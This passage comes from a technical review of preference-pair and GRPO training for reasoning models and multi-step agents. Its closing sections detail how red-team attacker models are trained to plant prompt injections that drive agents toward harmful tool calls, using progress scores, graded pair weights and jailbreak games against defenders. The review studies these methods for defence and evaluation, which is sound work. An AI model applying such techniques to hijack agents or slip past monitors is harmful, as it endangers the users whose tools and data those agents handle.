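On Math500, Llama-3.2-1B scored 26.2% before training and 36.6% after GRPO. A policy trained to revise its answers after fixed feedback scored 39.6%. With feedback from a trained critic instead, the score was 46.6%. The fixed feedback was a weak baseline because it was only a general request to think carefully. A version in which one model played both roles scored 46.8%, so the extra parameters of a separate critic don't explain the gain.

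All of the improvement over GRPO came from the revision. The trained critic raised accuracy by 11.4 points between the first answer and the second, so the first answers were right 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than GRPO's. The critic's feedback has to remain available when the model is in use, unlike a hint that the developer removes after training.

A critic also can't learn from a problem on which every revision fails, because its reward comes from the same checker. The critic could reduce the time before the first success on MBPP because the model was capable of solving some of the exercises, and eventually learned to do so with GRPO.

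### Training without any reward

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim that a model can improve before it receives any reward. They compare this to experiments in which rats that had explored a maze without food quickly found their way once food appeared. They first train the model without rewards, giving every attempt an advantage of 1 whether it is right or wrong, and then train it with rewards as usual.

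Xiong and colleagues tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on six sets of math problems. The unrewarded stage raised the average score by 2.4 to 12.9 points. After the rewarded stage, the models scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models trained with rewards throughout. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes the smaller differences hard to trust. If each stage ran for the 500 steps that Xiong and colleagues list, the two-stage models also had twice as much training.

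The gains in the unrewarded stage look real, but they may come from a reward for short answers. If all fresh attempts have the same advantage, the average update should be zero, because score vectors average to zero. However, the training formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, which for fresh attempts has exactly the same effect as a reward of 1/length. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.0% to 64.4% on GSM8K in this stage. It could probably solve many of these grade-school problems already and was losing marks for rambling or for badly presented answers. Repeating the experiment without the division by length would test this explanation.

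Xiong and colleagues also prove that unrewarded training can't make the model worse if the policy that writes the attempts already favours better words more strongly than the reference policy does. This is a strong assumption. The two policies are the same at the start of training, and in that case the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The experiments provide little evidence that the method helps when no attempt succeeds. Three of the models scored zero on AIME 2024 at the start and still scored zero after the unrewarded stage, at the checkpoint with the best average. Results were mixed on tasks that involve operating a computer or phone. At locating items on a screen, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 62.2% to 71.8%, while a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 78.4% to 77.3%.

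### Pairs made of two failures

Failed attempts at hard problems differ in quality. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) had two 30-billion-parameter models continue from the reasoning in earlier attempts, and found that a substantial share of the wrong attempts had been on the right path. A judge could use such differences to form preference pairs, but it would have to assess the reasoning itself, because continuing the attempts doesn't show which is better if every continuation fails.

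*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested such a judge with numerical step rewards instead of pairs. The judge never saw the correct answers. Its rewards worked as well as checking answers on the full MATH training set, but worse on a set of 1,758 hard problems. The starting model had failed all eight attempts on 823 of these and had solved the other 935 between one and three times, so the answer checker still had successes to reward. The experiment therefore shows that the judge was a poor substitute for rare successes, but not whether it was better than no reward on the 823 problems the model had never solved.

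The star-graph helpers would not have been enough to produce useful pairs either. Their step rewards add up to the same total for every failed attempt at a given graph, apart from sampling noise, so comparing the totals of two failures would give a tie. A developer would have to compare something else, such as how many correct steps each attempt took before the helper could no longer finish it.

A pair can also include a success from outside the policy's ordinary attempts, such as one that the model reached with a hint. A developer could pair that success with a failure reached without a hint, because DPO can train on attempts that the current policy did not write. Liao and colleagues tested something similar with GRPO by training the model on hinted attempts as if it had written them without the hint. The model's average score was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% when the hint stayed in its input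 during training. DPO might better handle this mismatch between how the attempts were written and how they are used in training, but it could also train the model to recognise traces of a hint instead of the reasoning that made the attempt succeed.

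## Experiments with multi-step language agents

A language agent takes an action, such as clicking a link or running a command, reads the result and chooses the next action, often taking ten or more steps before it receives any reward. A whole-run pair compares two complete attempts, while a step-level pair compares two single actions. A same-state pair is a step-level pair in which both actions start from the same situation, with the same history. On long tasks, same-state pairs have worked better than whole-run pairs, though part of their advantage comes from the extra information developers use to build them.

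### Nine good actions and one bad one

Suppose an agent takes ten actions to buy a shirt. It finds the right product, picks the wrong colour at the seventh action, then fills in the address and pays. DPO applies one weight to a whole attempt, so a preference pair that rejects this attempt pushes down the probability of all ten actions, although nine were right.

The damage depends on the successful attempt in the pair. If it took the same first six actions on the same pages, the terms for those actions cancel, and the update affects only the choice of colour and the actions after it. The update still discourages the failed attempt's last three actions, which were sensible. If the successful attempt began with a different search, it passed through different pages, and the terms cancel only partly. The update then encourages good actions on one set of pages and discourages equally good actions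 on another.

In longer tasks, more good actions risk being penalized because the attempt as a whole failed. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each action right in a ten-action task, and needs all ten to be right, it succeeds in 35% of attempts. In its failed attempts, 85% of the actions are still right. In a 30-action task with the same success rate, that share rises to 95%.

*STEP* (2025) gives examples from OSWorld and AndroidWorld, benchmarks for agents that operate a computer or a phone, in which a successful and a failed attempt share similar steps until one critical decision. When whole attempts are labeled, the same action in the same situation can count as correct in one attempt and incorrect in another, which is also a problem for GRPO. In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the rate of these conflicts as 38.7% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites,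 and 27.0% on their own Chinese shopping tasks.

### Early results with whole-run pairs

Preference pairs made from whole runs can still help. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimization, which first trains a model to imitate expert runs. The model then tries each training task once. If its reward differs from the expert's, the two runs form a pair for DPO.

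The experiments tested the method with Llama-2-7B-Chat on WebShop (a simulated online shop), ScienceWorld (science experiments described in text) and ALFWorld (household chores), where expert attempts average about 5, 14 and 10 turns. The table gives average rewards out of 100. The last three methods start from the imitation model. "New" tasks are variations absent from training.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
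|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Adding the model's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| Whole-run pairs | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Training on preference pairs of whole runs gave the best result in every column. PPO did especially badly on ALFWorld, which, unlike the other two environments, rewards only complete success.

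However, the experts supplied a good attempt to pair with every failure, even when the model rarely succeeded. When Song and colleagues removed the expert attempts and had the untrained model build pairs from its own WebShop attempts, its average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Imitating its own successes raised the reward to 48.4, and then training on pairs raised it to 51.2. On ALFWorld, a second round of training on pairs left the agent performing worse than it did with imitation alone.

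Song and colleagues also tried step-level pairs, which did worse than whole-run pairs. The agent followed an expert attempt up to some step and then finished the task by itself. If it ended with a lower reward than the expert, its first independent action became the rejected half of a pair. With the settings used for whole-run pairs, the average WebShop reward fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β raised it only to 62.8, slightly below the reward from imitation.

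They suspect that the labels were inaccurate, which seems likely. Suppose the agent makes a sound choice and must then get four more actions right, each with a 90% chance. It fails in 34% of attempts, and each time the sound choice is labeled bad.

### Two actions on the same page

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) also began with whole-run pairs in *Agent Q*. Their starting model completed 28.6% of WebShop tasks. Imitating successful attempts raised this to 31.3%, and DPO on whole-run pairs raised it to 40.6% according to the paper's text, or 37.5% according to a figure caption. The trained agent still almost never looked past the first page of search results.

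To obtain same-state pairs, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several continuations from the same point and averages their results. On each page, the agent proposes several actions, and a critic, which is the same base model with a different prompt, ranks them. The search continues some of these to the end of the task and credits the result, 1 or 0, to every action along the way. The value of action a in situation h is then

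Q(h, a) = α × (average result of attempts that took a) + (1 − α) × (critic's score for a)

Two actions on the same page form a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold. Putta and colleagues adapt the theorem by Setlur and colleagues to this setting. They show that DPO's best policy is also the best policy for the whole task under the KL penalty, provided the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the correct action values. The search only estimates those values, partly from the critic's scores.

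On WebShop, where attempts average 6.8 steps, the full method gained only 0.9 points over whole-run DPO. Putta and colleagues then moved to OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site where tasks average 13.9 steps. Their WebShop model succeeded in 0.0% of bookings, so they replaced it with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The methods in the last three rows of the table all start from the imitation model.

| Training on OpenTable | Success rate |
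|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Imitating 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| Whole-run pairs | 71.8% |
| Same-page pairs, valued by results alone | 75.2% |
| Same-page pairs, valued by results and the critic | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating successes, and a model that never succeeded could not have supplied any. Same-page pairs added 3.4 points to the result from whole-run pairs, but that gap would be only about 1.2 standard errors even with 500 test bookings. The critic added another 6.5 points, so new information about individual actions seems to have helped more than changing the pairing alone. The longer task also gained more than the shorter one, as expected from the credit-assignment argument, but the two experiments used different models.

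### Same-state pairs for safe behaviour

In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of pair more directly. They trained Qwen3-VL-32B to plan the actions of a simulated household robot, which could complete a task and still break a safety rule. In one task, the robot had to move a peach from the fridge to a dirty plate. To do this safely, it also had to wipe the plate first and close the fridge.

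When the robot breaks a rule, GPT-4o identifies the responsible step and gives short feedback. The simulator returns to that step, and the robot's model tries again with the feedback in its input. The new action becomes the chosen one in a preference pair, and the original becomes the rejected one. Lee and colleagues then delete the feedback, so both actions have the same input. This resembles matching a success reached with a hint to a failure reached without one.

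The table shows the percentage of tasks completed safely. The second test set adds a distracting object to each scene, and the third changes the object the robot must handle.

| Training | Original tasks (32) | Extra object (147) | Changed target (138) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Imitating safe actions | 21.9 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Whole-run pairs | 0.0 | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| Whole-run pairs, both attempts completing the task | 0.0 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
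| Same-state pairs, after imitation | 28.1 | 35.5 | 46.9 |
| Same-state pairs with another loss, no imitation | 21.9 | 30.6 | 39.1 |

Both whole-run versions stayed near the untrained baseline. They used the same DPO loss and amount of data as the main same-state version, so the loss and the data can't explain the difference. The imitation stage can't explain it either, since same-state pairs without that stage reached 25.0% on the original tasks. In the last row, Lee and colleagues kept the same-state pairs but replaced DPO with APO-zero, another preference loss. The results still far exceeded those from whole-run pairs, so how the pairs were built mattered more than the choice of loss.

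However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared starting point. GPT-4o helped to find the critical step and the safer action for the same-state pairs, while the whole-run pairs contained only the robot's own safe and unsafe attempts. Imitating the safe actions alone also produced most of the gain. On the original tasks, adding the rejected actions raised the number of safe completions from seven to nine out of 32.

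Even that small difference is uncertain, because Lee and colleagues trained each version once and chose the best checkpoint on the same 32 tasks. The same-state version scored 28.1% at step 30 and 16.1% at step 50. Its larger lead over whole-run pairs on the other two test sets is more convincing. The gain in safety came with lower overall task completion, which fell from 65.6% to 59.4% on the original tasks and from 80.3% to 69.4% on those with a changed target.

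Deleting the feedback was important, as a version trained with it and then run without it completed only 13.8% of the original tasks safely. In the earlier mathematics experiments, however, training on hinted attempts with the hint deleted lowered the average score. SafeBranch may have avoided that problem by keeping only actions that a judge could justify without the feedback.

### Where the figure of 6.5% comes from

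Verma recommends step-level pairs for a web agent. A checker passes or fails each action. The developer groups actions from different attempts by web address, page content and goal, then pairs a passing action with a failing one from the same group. According to Verma's book, pairing whole attempts instead lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, a figure the book credits to tree-guided preference optimization (TGPO), the method of Chen, Zhao and colleagues.

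Their paper does contain a gap of 6.5 points, between 78.6% for TGPO and 72.1% for DPO on 50 Chinese shopping tasks. But the DPO baseline already used step-level labels, so the gap doesn't measure the cost of pairing whole attempts. (The 6.5 points that Agent Q gained from its critic are a coincidence.)

TGPO merges matching situations from many attempts into a tree. It scores each action for progress towards the goal, for having the intended effect and for correct format, and subtracts a point if the agent returns to an earlier situation. It then pairs actions that branch from the same point and multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

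|r_chosen − r_rejected| / σ

where the r terms are the two actions' scores and σ is the standard deviation of the scores of all actions at that point. Chen and colleagues intend this weight to concentrate training on the most important decisions. If only two actions branch from a point, however, σ is half the difference between their scores and the weight is always 2. The weight can't then distinguish an important decision from a trivial one.

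Another of their experiments gives better evidence about step labels. They used KTO, a method that learns from individual examples marked good or bad, with whole-attempt labels in one version and labels from the tree in another. The tree labels raised success from 27.1% to 34.4% on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web and from 72.9% to 77.6% on the shopping tasks. Both versions learned without pairs, so the gain came from better credit assignment.

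### Attempts of different lengths

A successful run may take six actions, while a failed run continues until it reaches a limit of 30. Whole-run DPO can compare their summed log-probabilities without matching the steps, but the update then raises the probabilities of six actions and lowers those of 30. Training can reduce the loss by making long runs unlikely, regardless of why this run failed.

Matching the attempts step by step creates a different problem, because an extra action in one attempt has no counterpart in the other. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, ran into this with phone agents that had to follow a user's attitude to privacy. An agent for a cautious user might refuse permissions and log out afterwards, so its attempt could be longer than one for a user who values convenience. Lin and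 colleagues filled the gaps in the shorter attempt with a placeholder meaning "no action". Ordinary DPO treated these placeholders as real choices, which added noise.

Lin and colleagues made two changes to the DPO loss. The first ignores any position where the chosen attempt has a placeholder. A placeholder in the rejected attempt still counts, because it can show that taking a protective action was better than skipping it. The second gives more weight to steps that express the user's preference. On a 100-point scale for following that preference, DPO scored 31.9. Ignoring placeholders in the chosen attempt raised the score to 35.5, weighting the steps raised it to 38.9, and both together raised it to 46.2. Task success barely changed, but the pairs compared two acceptable ways to complete a task rather than a success with a failure. Pairing single actions taken from the same state avoids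 the need to match steps between attempts.

### What step-level pairs cost

A developer who wants a same-state pair has to return the agent to an earlier situation or find two attempts that reached it independently. SafeBranch relies on a simulator that can restore any state exactly. But a live website may offer no way to undo a payment or a sent email, and Putta and colleagues warn that search on such sites could lead to serious mistakes.

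Matching situations across stored attempts avoids having to undo actions, but two pages can look alike while their shopping baskets differ. *EvoCUA* (2026), a method for agents that operate computers, uses a vision-language model to align a failed attempt with a successful one around the error. It pairs the wrong action with a correction. It then builds a second pair from the situation just after the error. In the chosen response, the agent recognises the mistake, and in the rejected one, it continues despite it. The agent can learn from these pairs both to avoid the error and to recover from it.

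A same-state pair can also compare everything that follows the shared point, as an analysis in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. Training on such a pair still lowers the probability of good actions that come after the mistake in the rejected continuation. Comparing only the first actions after the shared point avoids this, provided the developer can tell which action was better.

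One way to judge an action is to finish the task several times from that point, as Setlur and colleagues did to find the "first pit" in mathematics. This takes many completions and gives little information when success is rare. In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) used repeated completions in written reasoning, then trained a reward model on the results to reduce computation and noise. Adding preference pairs ranked by that model raised accuracy on LogiQA-v2, a logic test, from 53.1% to 55.5%.

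A critic or safety checker can label actions without waiting for a success, but this also takes work. Lee and colleagues spent 64.2 GPU-hours collecting attempts and only 2.9 on training, and made 1,875 calls to GPT-4o. Their 608 attempts produced 753 raw pairs, of which 633 passed the checks. In 390 of the 743 candidates left after merging duplicates, an action was unsafe because of an earlier step, so labeling it required the whole history. In the same amount of time, returning to the critical step still produced 5.2 times as many usable pairs as waiting for them to arise naturally.

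Some mistakes, such as repeated actions, are easier to label. *DeLoop* (2026) makes pairs from places where an agent repeated an action and later broke out of the loop. This needs no outside judge, though leaving a loop doesn't prove that the new action was right. The usual fix for likelihood displacement is to add a term for the likelihood of the chosen action, but on one set of 8,000 such pairs, this raised the loop rate from 6.1% to 27.0%. Numerical rewards can also target loops. GRPO left a loop rate of 47.3% with one loop-related reward per attempt, and 18.3% with a penalty at each step and a broader mix of prompts.

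Even with a reliable label, the developer needs a better action to put in the pair. On a second household benchmark, SafetyALFRED, Lee and colleagues told the model the type of hazard and kept the model's new action only if it matched a known safe one. This produced 123 training pairs for property damage, where accuracy rose from 3.4% to 42.8%. It produced none for food spoilage, where accuracy stayed at 7.9%.

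## Red-team attackers trained on preference pairs

An attacker that plants a prompt injection writes one text, and the target then reads it and takes the steps. Most texts fail, but to different degrees. One may have no effect on the target's work, while another may lead the target through three of the four actions the attacker wanted. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) built preference pairs from such differences, using a method they call TrajRed.

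### How TrajRed builds its pairs

Zhu and Yang used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work with four suites of tasks: banking, travel booking, the chat program Slack, and a workspace with email and calendars. Each test case combines an ordinary user task with a harmful goal, and the attacker controls one piece of content that the target model may read while doing the task. The attack succeeds if the target completes the harmful goal. The main target was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and the attacker started from Qwen3.5-9B.

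The attacker receives one of six standard attack patterns and rewrites it to suit the case. Its input also includes the user's task, the harmful goal and a reference path, which lists, in order, the tool calls that would achieve the goal. Each combination of task, goal and pattern forms a context. The untrained attacker writes ten candidate attacks for every context, and the target then carries out the user's task with each candidate in place.

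The progress score of a candidate is

progress = (calls matched from the start of the reference path) / (length of the reference path)

The target may make other calls in between, but it must make the matched ones in order, starting with the first call in the path. If the path has four calls and the target makes the first, does some of the user's work, makes the second and stops, the score is 2/4. If it makes only the last three calls, the score is zero.

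TrajRed then pairs candidates from the same context, treats the one with the higher score as chosen, and keeps the pair only if the scores differ by at least 0.1. Because both candidates face the same task, an attack can't score higher just because its task was easier. The loss for each pair is the DPO loss multiplied by the difference in scores, so a pair with scores of 1 and 1/4 has a weight of 3/4. Zhu and Yang trained the attacker offline in one pass through the pairs, with β set to 0.05.

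The 559 training cases and six patterns make 3,354 contexts. With ten candidates each, these required 33,540 runs of the target and gave 16,143 pairs. Ten candidates can form 45 pairs, but on average fewer than five per context were kept. For a path of ten calls or fewer, any two different scores are at least 0.1 apart, so the threshold removes only ties, and a context in which one candidate differs from the rest gives at least nine pairs. If Zhu and Yang kept every pair that passed, at most 1,793 contexts contributed pairs. In the rest, at least 46% of all contexts, the ten candidates made equal progress and gave no pairs.

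### Why the size of the gap matters

Suppose one of ten candidates gets the target to make all four calls on a path, one gets it to make only the first, and eight get it to make none. The table shows the net push on each candidate in the first DPO update, up to a common factor.

| Candidate | Success and failure pairs | Progress pairs, unweighted | Progress pairs, weighted by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
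| Full success (score 1) | +9 | +9 | +8.75 |
| First call only (score 1/4) | −1 | +7 | +1.25 |
| No progress (score 0), each of eight | −1 | −2 | −1.25 |

Without weights, training pushes the model toward the candidate that achieved a quarter of the goal almost as strongly as toward the one that achieved all of it. Weighting each pair by the gap in progress scores makes the first push a seventh as strong as the second. The weights restore the score differences that ordinary pairs discard, as in the earlier example of eight failures and 21 pairs. Within a context, the first update is then proportional to the one GRPO would make with the progress scores as rewards.

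Zhu and Yang compared five versions of the attacker. Attack success and progress below are averages over the four suites, in percent.

| Training | Attack success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Imitating successes | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| Success and failure pairs | 37.0 | 41.0 |
| Progress pairs, unweighted | below 37.0 | 42.6 |
| Progress pairs, weighted by gap | 41.8 | 46.6 |

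The largest difference is between imitation and plain pairs. Imitating successes did slightly worse than no training, while adding failures as rejected examples beat the untrained attacker by nine points. The attacker probably learned something from the failures, as models did in the Minecraft and summarization experiments. The choice of contexts may also have helped. A context in which all ten candidates succeed adds ten examples to imitation training but no pairs, so a larger share of imitation training goes to cases the attacker has already mastered.

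Replacing success labels with progress scores did not help by itself. Attackers trained on unweighted progress pairs moved the target closer to the harmful goal on average, but completed the goal less often than attackers trained on plain success and failure pairs. Zhu and Yang suggest that small differences in progress add noise when they count as much as large ones. The worked example suggests a second reason. Unweighted pairs strongly reinforce attacks that achieve only the first step, so an attacker can raise its average progress without completing more goals.

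Gap weighting gave the best result on both measures. It led success-failure pairs by 4.8 points of attack success, but this lead is much less certain than the lead of those pairs over imitation. The held-out test set has 141 cases, with only 16 in Slack and 14 in travel, yet each suite counts for a quarter of the average. If three Slack cases had gone the other way, the average would have moved by 4.7 points. Average progress also ranged from 39.2% to 47.6% when Zhu and Yang varied the training setting β, a wider spread than the four points that weighting added.

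The ablation also provides little evidence about cases where success is rare. If every case were equally hard, an untrained attacker that succeeds in 28% of cases would fail ten times in a row only about 4% of the time. But difficulty varied, as the many tied contexts suggest. In the workspace suite, which supplied 58% of the training cases, the six unmodified patterns succeeded 1.0% of the time on average. Partial progress should be most valuable there, but the ablation reports only averages over all four suites. The fully trained attacker got the target to make the first harmful call in 51.6% of workspace cases, up from 12.4% for the unmodified patterns, and completed the goal in 16.9%.

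### What the progress score misses

A progress score based on a reference path can credit an attack for tool calls it didn't cause. Three of the six unmodified patterns never succeeded in the travel suite, yet each had an average progress of exactly 14.3%, most likely because the user's own task required some of the same tool calls. Across test cases, progress was higher where the harmless and harmful tasks shared more tools (a correlation of 0.21), but attack success was not. Comparing candidates within a context removes much of this error, because a call that the target makes every time gives all ten candidates the same credit. If the target makes the call only sometimes, the difference in credit can still create a false preference.

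A successful attack can also get a low score. One of the attackers that Zhu and Yang tested for comparison had a success rate of 19.0% in travel but an average progress of only 11.9%, which is possible only if some successful attacks departed from the reference path. TrajRed could label such an attack as the worse one in a pair. Giving every successful attack a score of 1, whatever path the target took, would be a simple fix.

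A low success rate can also mean that the target was too weak to carry out the attack, rather than that it resisted. TrajRed's attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against a target with 0.6 billion parameters, 41.8% against one with 4 billion, and 18.7% against one with 14 billion. The smallest target completed only 10.2% of ordinary tasks, so weakness probably explains its result. An attacker training against it would see almost no successes and little progress, and changing the loss could not produce either.

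Zhu and Yang also used the high-risk runs that TrajRed found as reference material for a monitor that checks incoming content and proposed actions while the target works. With the monitor in place, TrajRed's success rate fell from 41.8% to 0.0%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 54.0% to 52.7%.

### Success and failure pairs against web agents

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) trained an earlier attacker for web agents using simple success-or-failure labels. GPT-4 wrote ten candidate injections for each of 240 training tasks, and the researchers recorded whether each one led the target to take the intended wrong action. They trained a 7-billion-parameter attacker to imitate the successful injections, then applied DPO to pairs of one successful and one failed injection from the same web page. They chose DPO because they expected positive feedback to be sparse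 and other reinforcement learning methods to be unstable.

On 200 test tasks, the attacker succeeded 69.5% of the time after imitation and 97.5% after DPO. In the cooking domain, the rate rose from 49.2% to 98.0%. GPT-4 had written both candidates in every pair, so the attacker could not learn to tell them apart by their author's style. Some candidates with opposite results differed by a single word, so the pairs could include failures almost identical to successes.

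This gain from failures is larger than TrajRed's, but the task was easier to learn. An attack counted as successful if it changed one action at one step, so the attacker didn't have to cause a long sequence of actions. The attacker was also succeeding often by the time DPO began, regardless of how often GPT-4's candidates had succeeded. The result supports using preference pairs to make a fairly good attacker reliable, but gives no evidence about an attacker whose success rate starts near zero.

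The comparisons do not isolate the effect of the loss. One method optimized its attacks against a different, open model and succeeded 0.0% of the time, another used handwritten attacks (45.4%), and a third had GPT-4 write attacks without learning from the target's responses (64.3%). The gap therefore mostly reflects the value of feedback from the target. When Xu and colleagues took attacks that had worked on an agent running GPT-4V and tried them on one running Gemini 1.5, only 18.0% succeeded, while an attacker trained against the Gemini agent reached 99.8%. Preference labels from one target may therefore be a poor guide to another, or to the same target after its developers repair it.

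### TrajRed against other attackers

Zhu and Yang also ran AdvAgent on AgentDojo, along with RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with GRPO on final success. TrajRed's average success rate was 41.8%, AdvAgent's 34.9% and RL-Hammer's 16.6%. They resampled the test cases and found that TrajRed's lead was statistically significant. Resampling does not show how much the result would change if they retrained the attackers.

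About two-thirds of TrajRed's lead over AdvAgent comes from the 16 Slack cases, where TrajRed succeeded 77.1% of the time and AdvAgent 58.3%. If every test case counts equally, instead of every suite, the success rates are about 29% for TrajRed and 25% for AdvAgent. TrajRed was ahead in all four suites, but by less than two points in banking and workspace.

The 25-point gap between TrajRed and RL-Hammer does not isolate the effect of using DPO instead of GRPO. Nearly half of it existed before any DPO training, when TrajRed's attacker already achieved 28.0%, compared with RL-Hammer's 16.6%. The untrained attacker could see the reference path and adapt proven patterns, whereas RL-Hammer wrote its attacks freely. The rest of the gap also reflects the difference between progress scores and final success.

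AdvAgent and RL-Hammer are a closer comparison because both write free-form attacks. AdvAgent, which was trained with DPO, did about twice as well, but the two differ in more than the training algorithm. AdvAgent's training begins with a round of imitation, and Zhu and Yang describe its feedback as based on the desired tool calls instead of the final result. They also based every method's training budget on the same pool of stored runs, which suits DPO better than GRPO. A clean test would give GRPO the same patterns and progress scores as TrajRed. GRPO's first update would then point in the same direction as TrajRed's within each context, so a large difference in the final result would be surprising and informative.

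### Scores that can rank any two failures

TrajRed's score has only a few possible values, so ties are common. A score that varies continuously almost never ties. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, used one to search for unsafe replies that could arise in ordinary conversation. Their targets were language models without later safety training. The attacker continues a harmless online discussion, the target continues from there, and the attacker's score is

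α × (unsafety of the target's reply) + ζ × (unsafety of the whole exchange) + γ × (average log-probability of the attacker's words)

The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 supplies the first two terms as probabilities. The target supplies the third, which is higher when the attacker's text is something the target might have written. Hardy and colleagues wanted likely text because it is harder to filter out, can come up in normal use, and makes better training examples for repairing the target.

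The attacker writes two continuations of the same conversation, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen half of a pair. The attacker then writes two continuations of each resulting conversation, so three turns give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs from one opening. These are same-state pairs like those in the agent experiments, and they are easy to collect because a conversation, unlike a live website, is simple to copy. Training is online throughout.

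The loss is IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected attempts. Hardy and colleagues prefer it to DPO because their score combines several aims. That reason is not entirely convincing, since the score is a weighted sum, which is still a single number and ranks attempts consistently. A better reason is that IPO has an advantage when labels have little noise, as they do when a formula produces them. In practice, their setting makes the target margin a change of 50 in the log-odds, which hardly restrains the attacker.

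The table shows the share of replies from Llama-3.1-8B that the classifier rated more likely unsafe than safe.

| Source of the attacks | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 2.6% |
| Prompts written by people | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter (training on successful attacks only) | 5.7% |
| Imitation of a set of toxic prompts | 7.4% |
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% |

This attacker initially succeeded only 2.6% of the time, much less often than TrajRed's or AdvAgent's, and at that rate both attempts in a pair fail about 95% of the time. Its rise to 39.0% is the best sign among these experiments that graded comparisons can improve an attacker that rarely succeeds at first. But the attacker also had help from the set of toxic prompts, which training used as what Hardy and colleagues call weak supervision. The figures come from a single training run, and no version used the same score with GRPO or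 the same pairs with DPO. The most similar method is AdvPrompter, which lacks rejected attempts but also differs in other ways.

The score also gives less useful feedback than its density suggests. When both replies are clearly safe, the first two terms are close to zero for both, so the likelihood term determines which attempt wins. Training on that pair makes the attacker's text more ordinary, which is one goal of the training, but brings the attacker no closer to eliciting an unsafe reply. Truong and colleagues' small penalties for length and tool calls had the same weakness when every attempt failed.

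The attacker's starting model also mattered a great deal. Attackers built from Mistral-7B drew replies with an average unsafety between 0.66 and 0.76 from four targets. Even with a score that ranks every pair, attackers built from TinyLlama, which has about 1 billion parameters, stayed at 0.07 or below against all four. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B attacker did about as well against a copy of itself.

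Developers who can read the target's probabilities can avoid waiting for a reply at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, start with a request that has a known good and a known bad answer. The attacker writes several variants of the request, and the score of each is

ln(P(bad answer) / P(good answer))

under the target, optionally minus a multiple of the same quantity under a reference model. The highest and lowest variants become a preference pair for the attacker's DPO training. The target then trains on the strongest variant, with the good answer as chosen and the bad one as rejected.

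Suppose one variant makes the bad answer a millionth as likely as the good one, and another makes it a thousandth as likely. Neither would produce the bad answer in a normal test, but their scores differ by 6.9, so the pair has a clear label. However, the score covers only one particular bad answer, and the target might fail in other ways. Wang and colleagues judge the method mainly by the repaired target, whose rate of harmful outputs fell from 5.88% to 0.43%. That drop makes the method a promising use of pairs in defence, but it is only indirect evidence of how well the attacker learned.

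### DPO and GRPO in the same game

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* comes closest to comparing the two algorithms under equal conditions. It trains an attacker and a defender together, each with its own parameters. The attacker rewrites a request in two ways, the defender answers both, and a judge model picks the answer that better serves the attacker's goal, so even two failed attacks can form a preference pair. A rewrite that keeps the original request's meaning automatically beats one that doesn't, which prevents the attacker from gaining an advantage by changing the subject.

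The researchers also trained a version with GRPO, in which the judge gives each answer a numerical score. The table shows how often three fixed sets of attacks succeed against the finished defender, Qwen2.5-7B, so lower figures mean better training.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, judge compares two answers | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO, judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
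| DPO with comparisons, attempts from the current models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO, judge scores each answer separately | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

DPO and GRPO performed about equally when the judge scored answers separately for both, although the first and last rows seem to favour DPO heavily. In that setting, DPO was slightly better on HarmBench, clearly worse on WildJailbreak and better on DAN. Asking the judge for comparisons made more difference than the choice of loss. When the researchers gave GRPO a judge that compared answers and converted its choices into scores, the defender became safer with GRPO too, though less useful.

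In the other two DPO versions, the attempts came from a copy of each model whose parameters were a running average of the model's recent ones, which made training steadier. The version in the third row did without this averaging, and it did worse than GRPO on two of the three tests. DPO therefore benefited from being able to train on another model's attempts, but that is separate from any benefit of pairing.

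With Llama-3.1-8B, the order reversed. HarmBench attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time against the GRPO defender and 7.4% of the time against the DPO defender. But the GRPO defender complied with only 45.6% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with 69.9% for the DPO defender.

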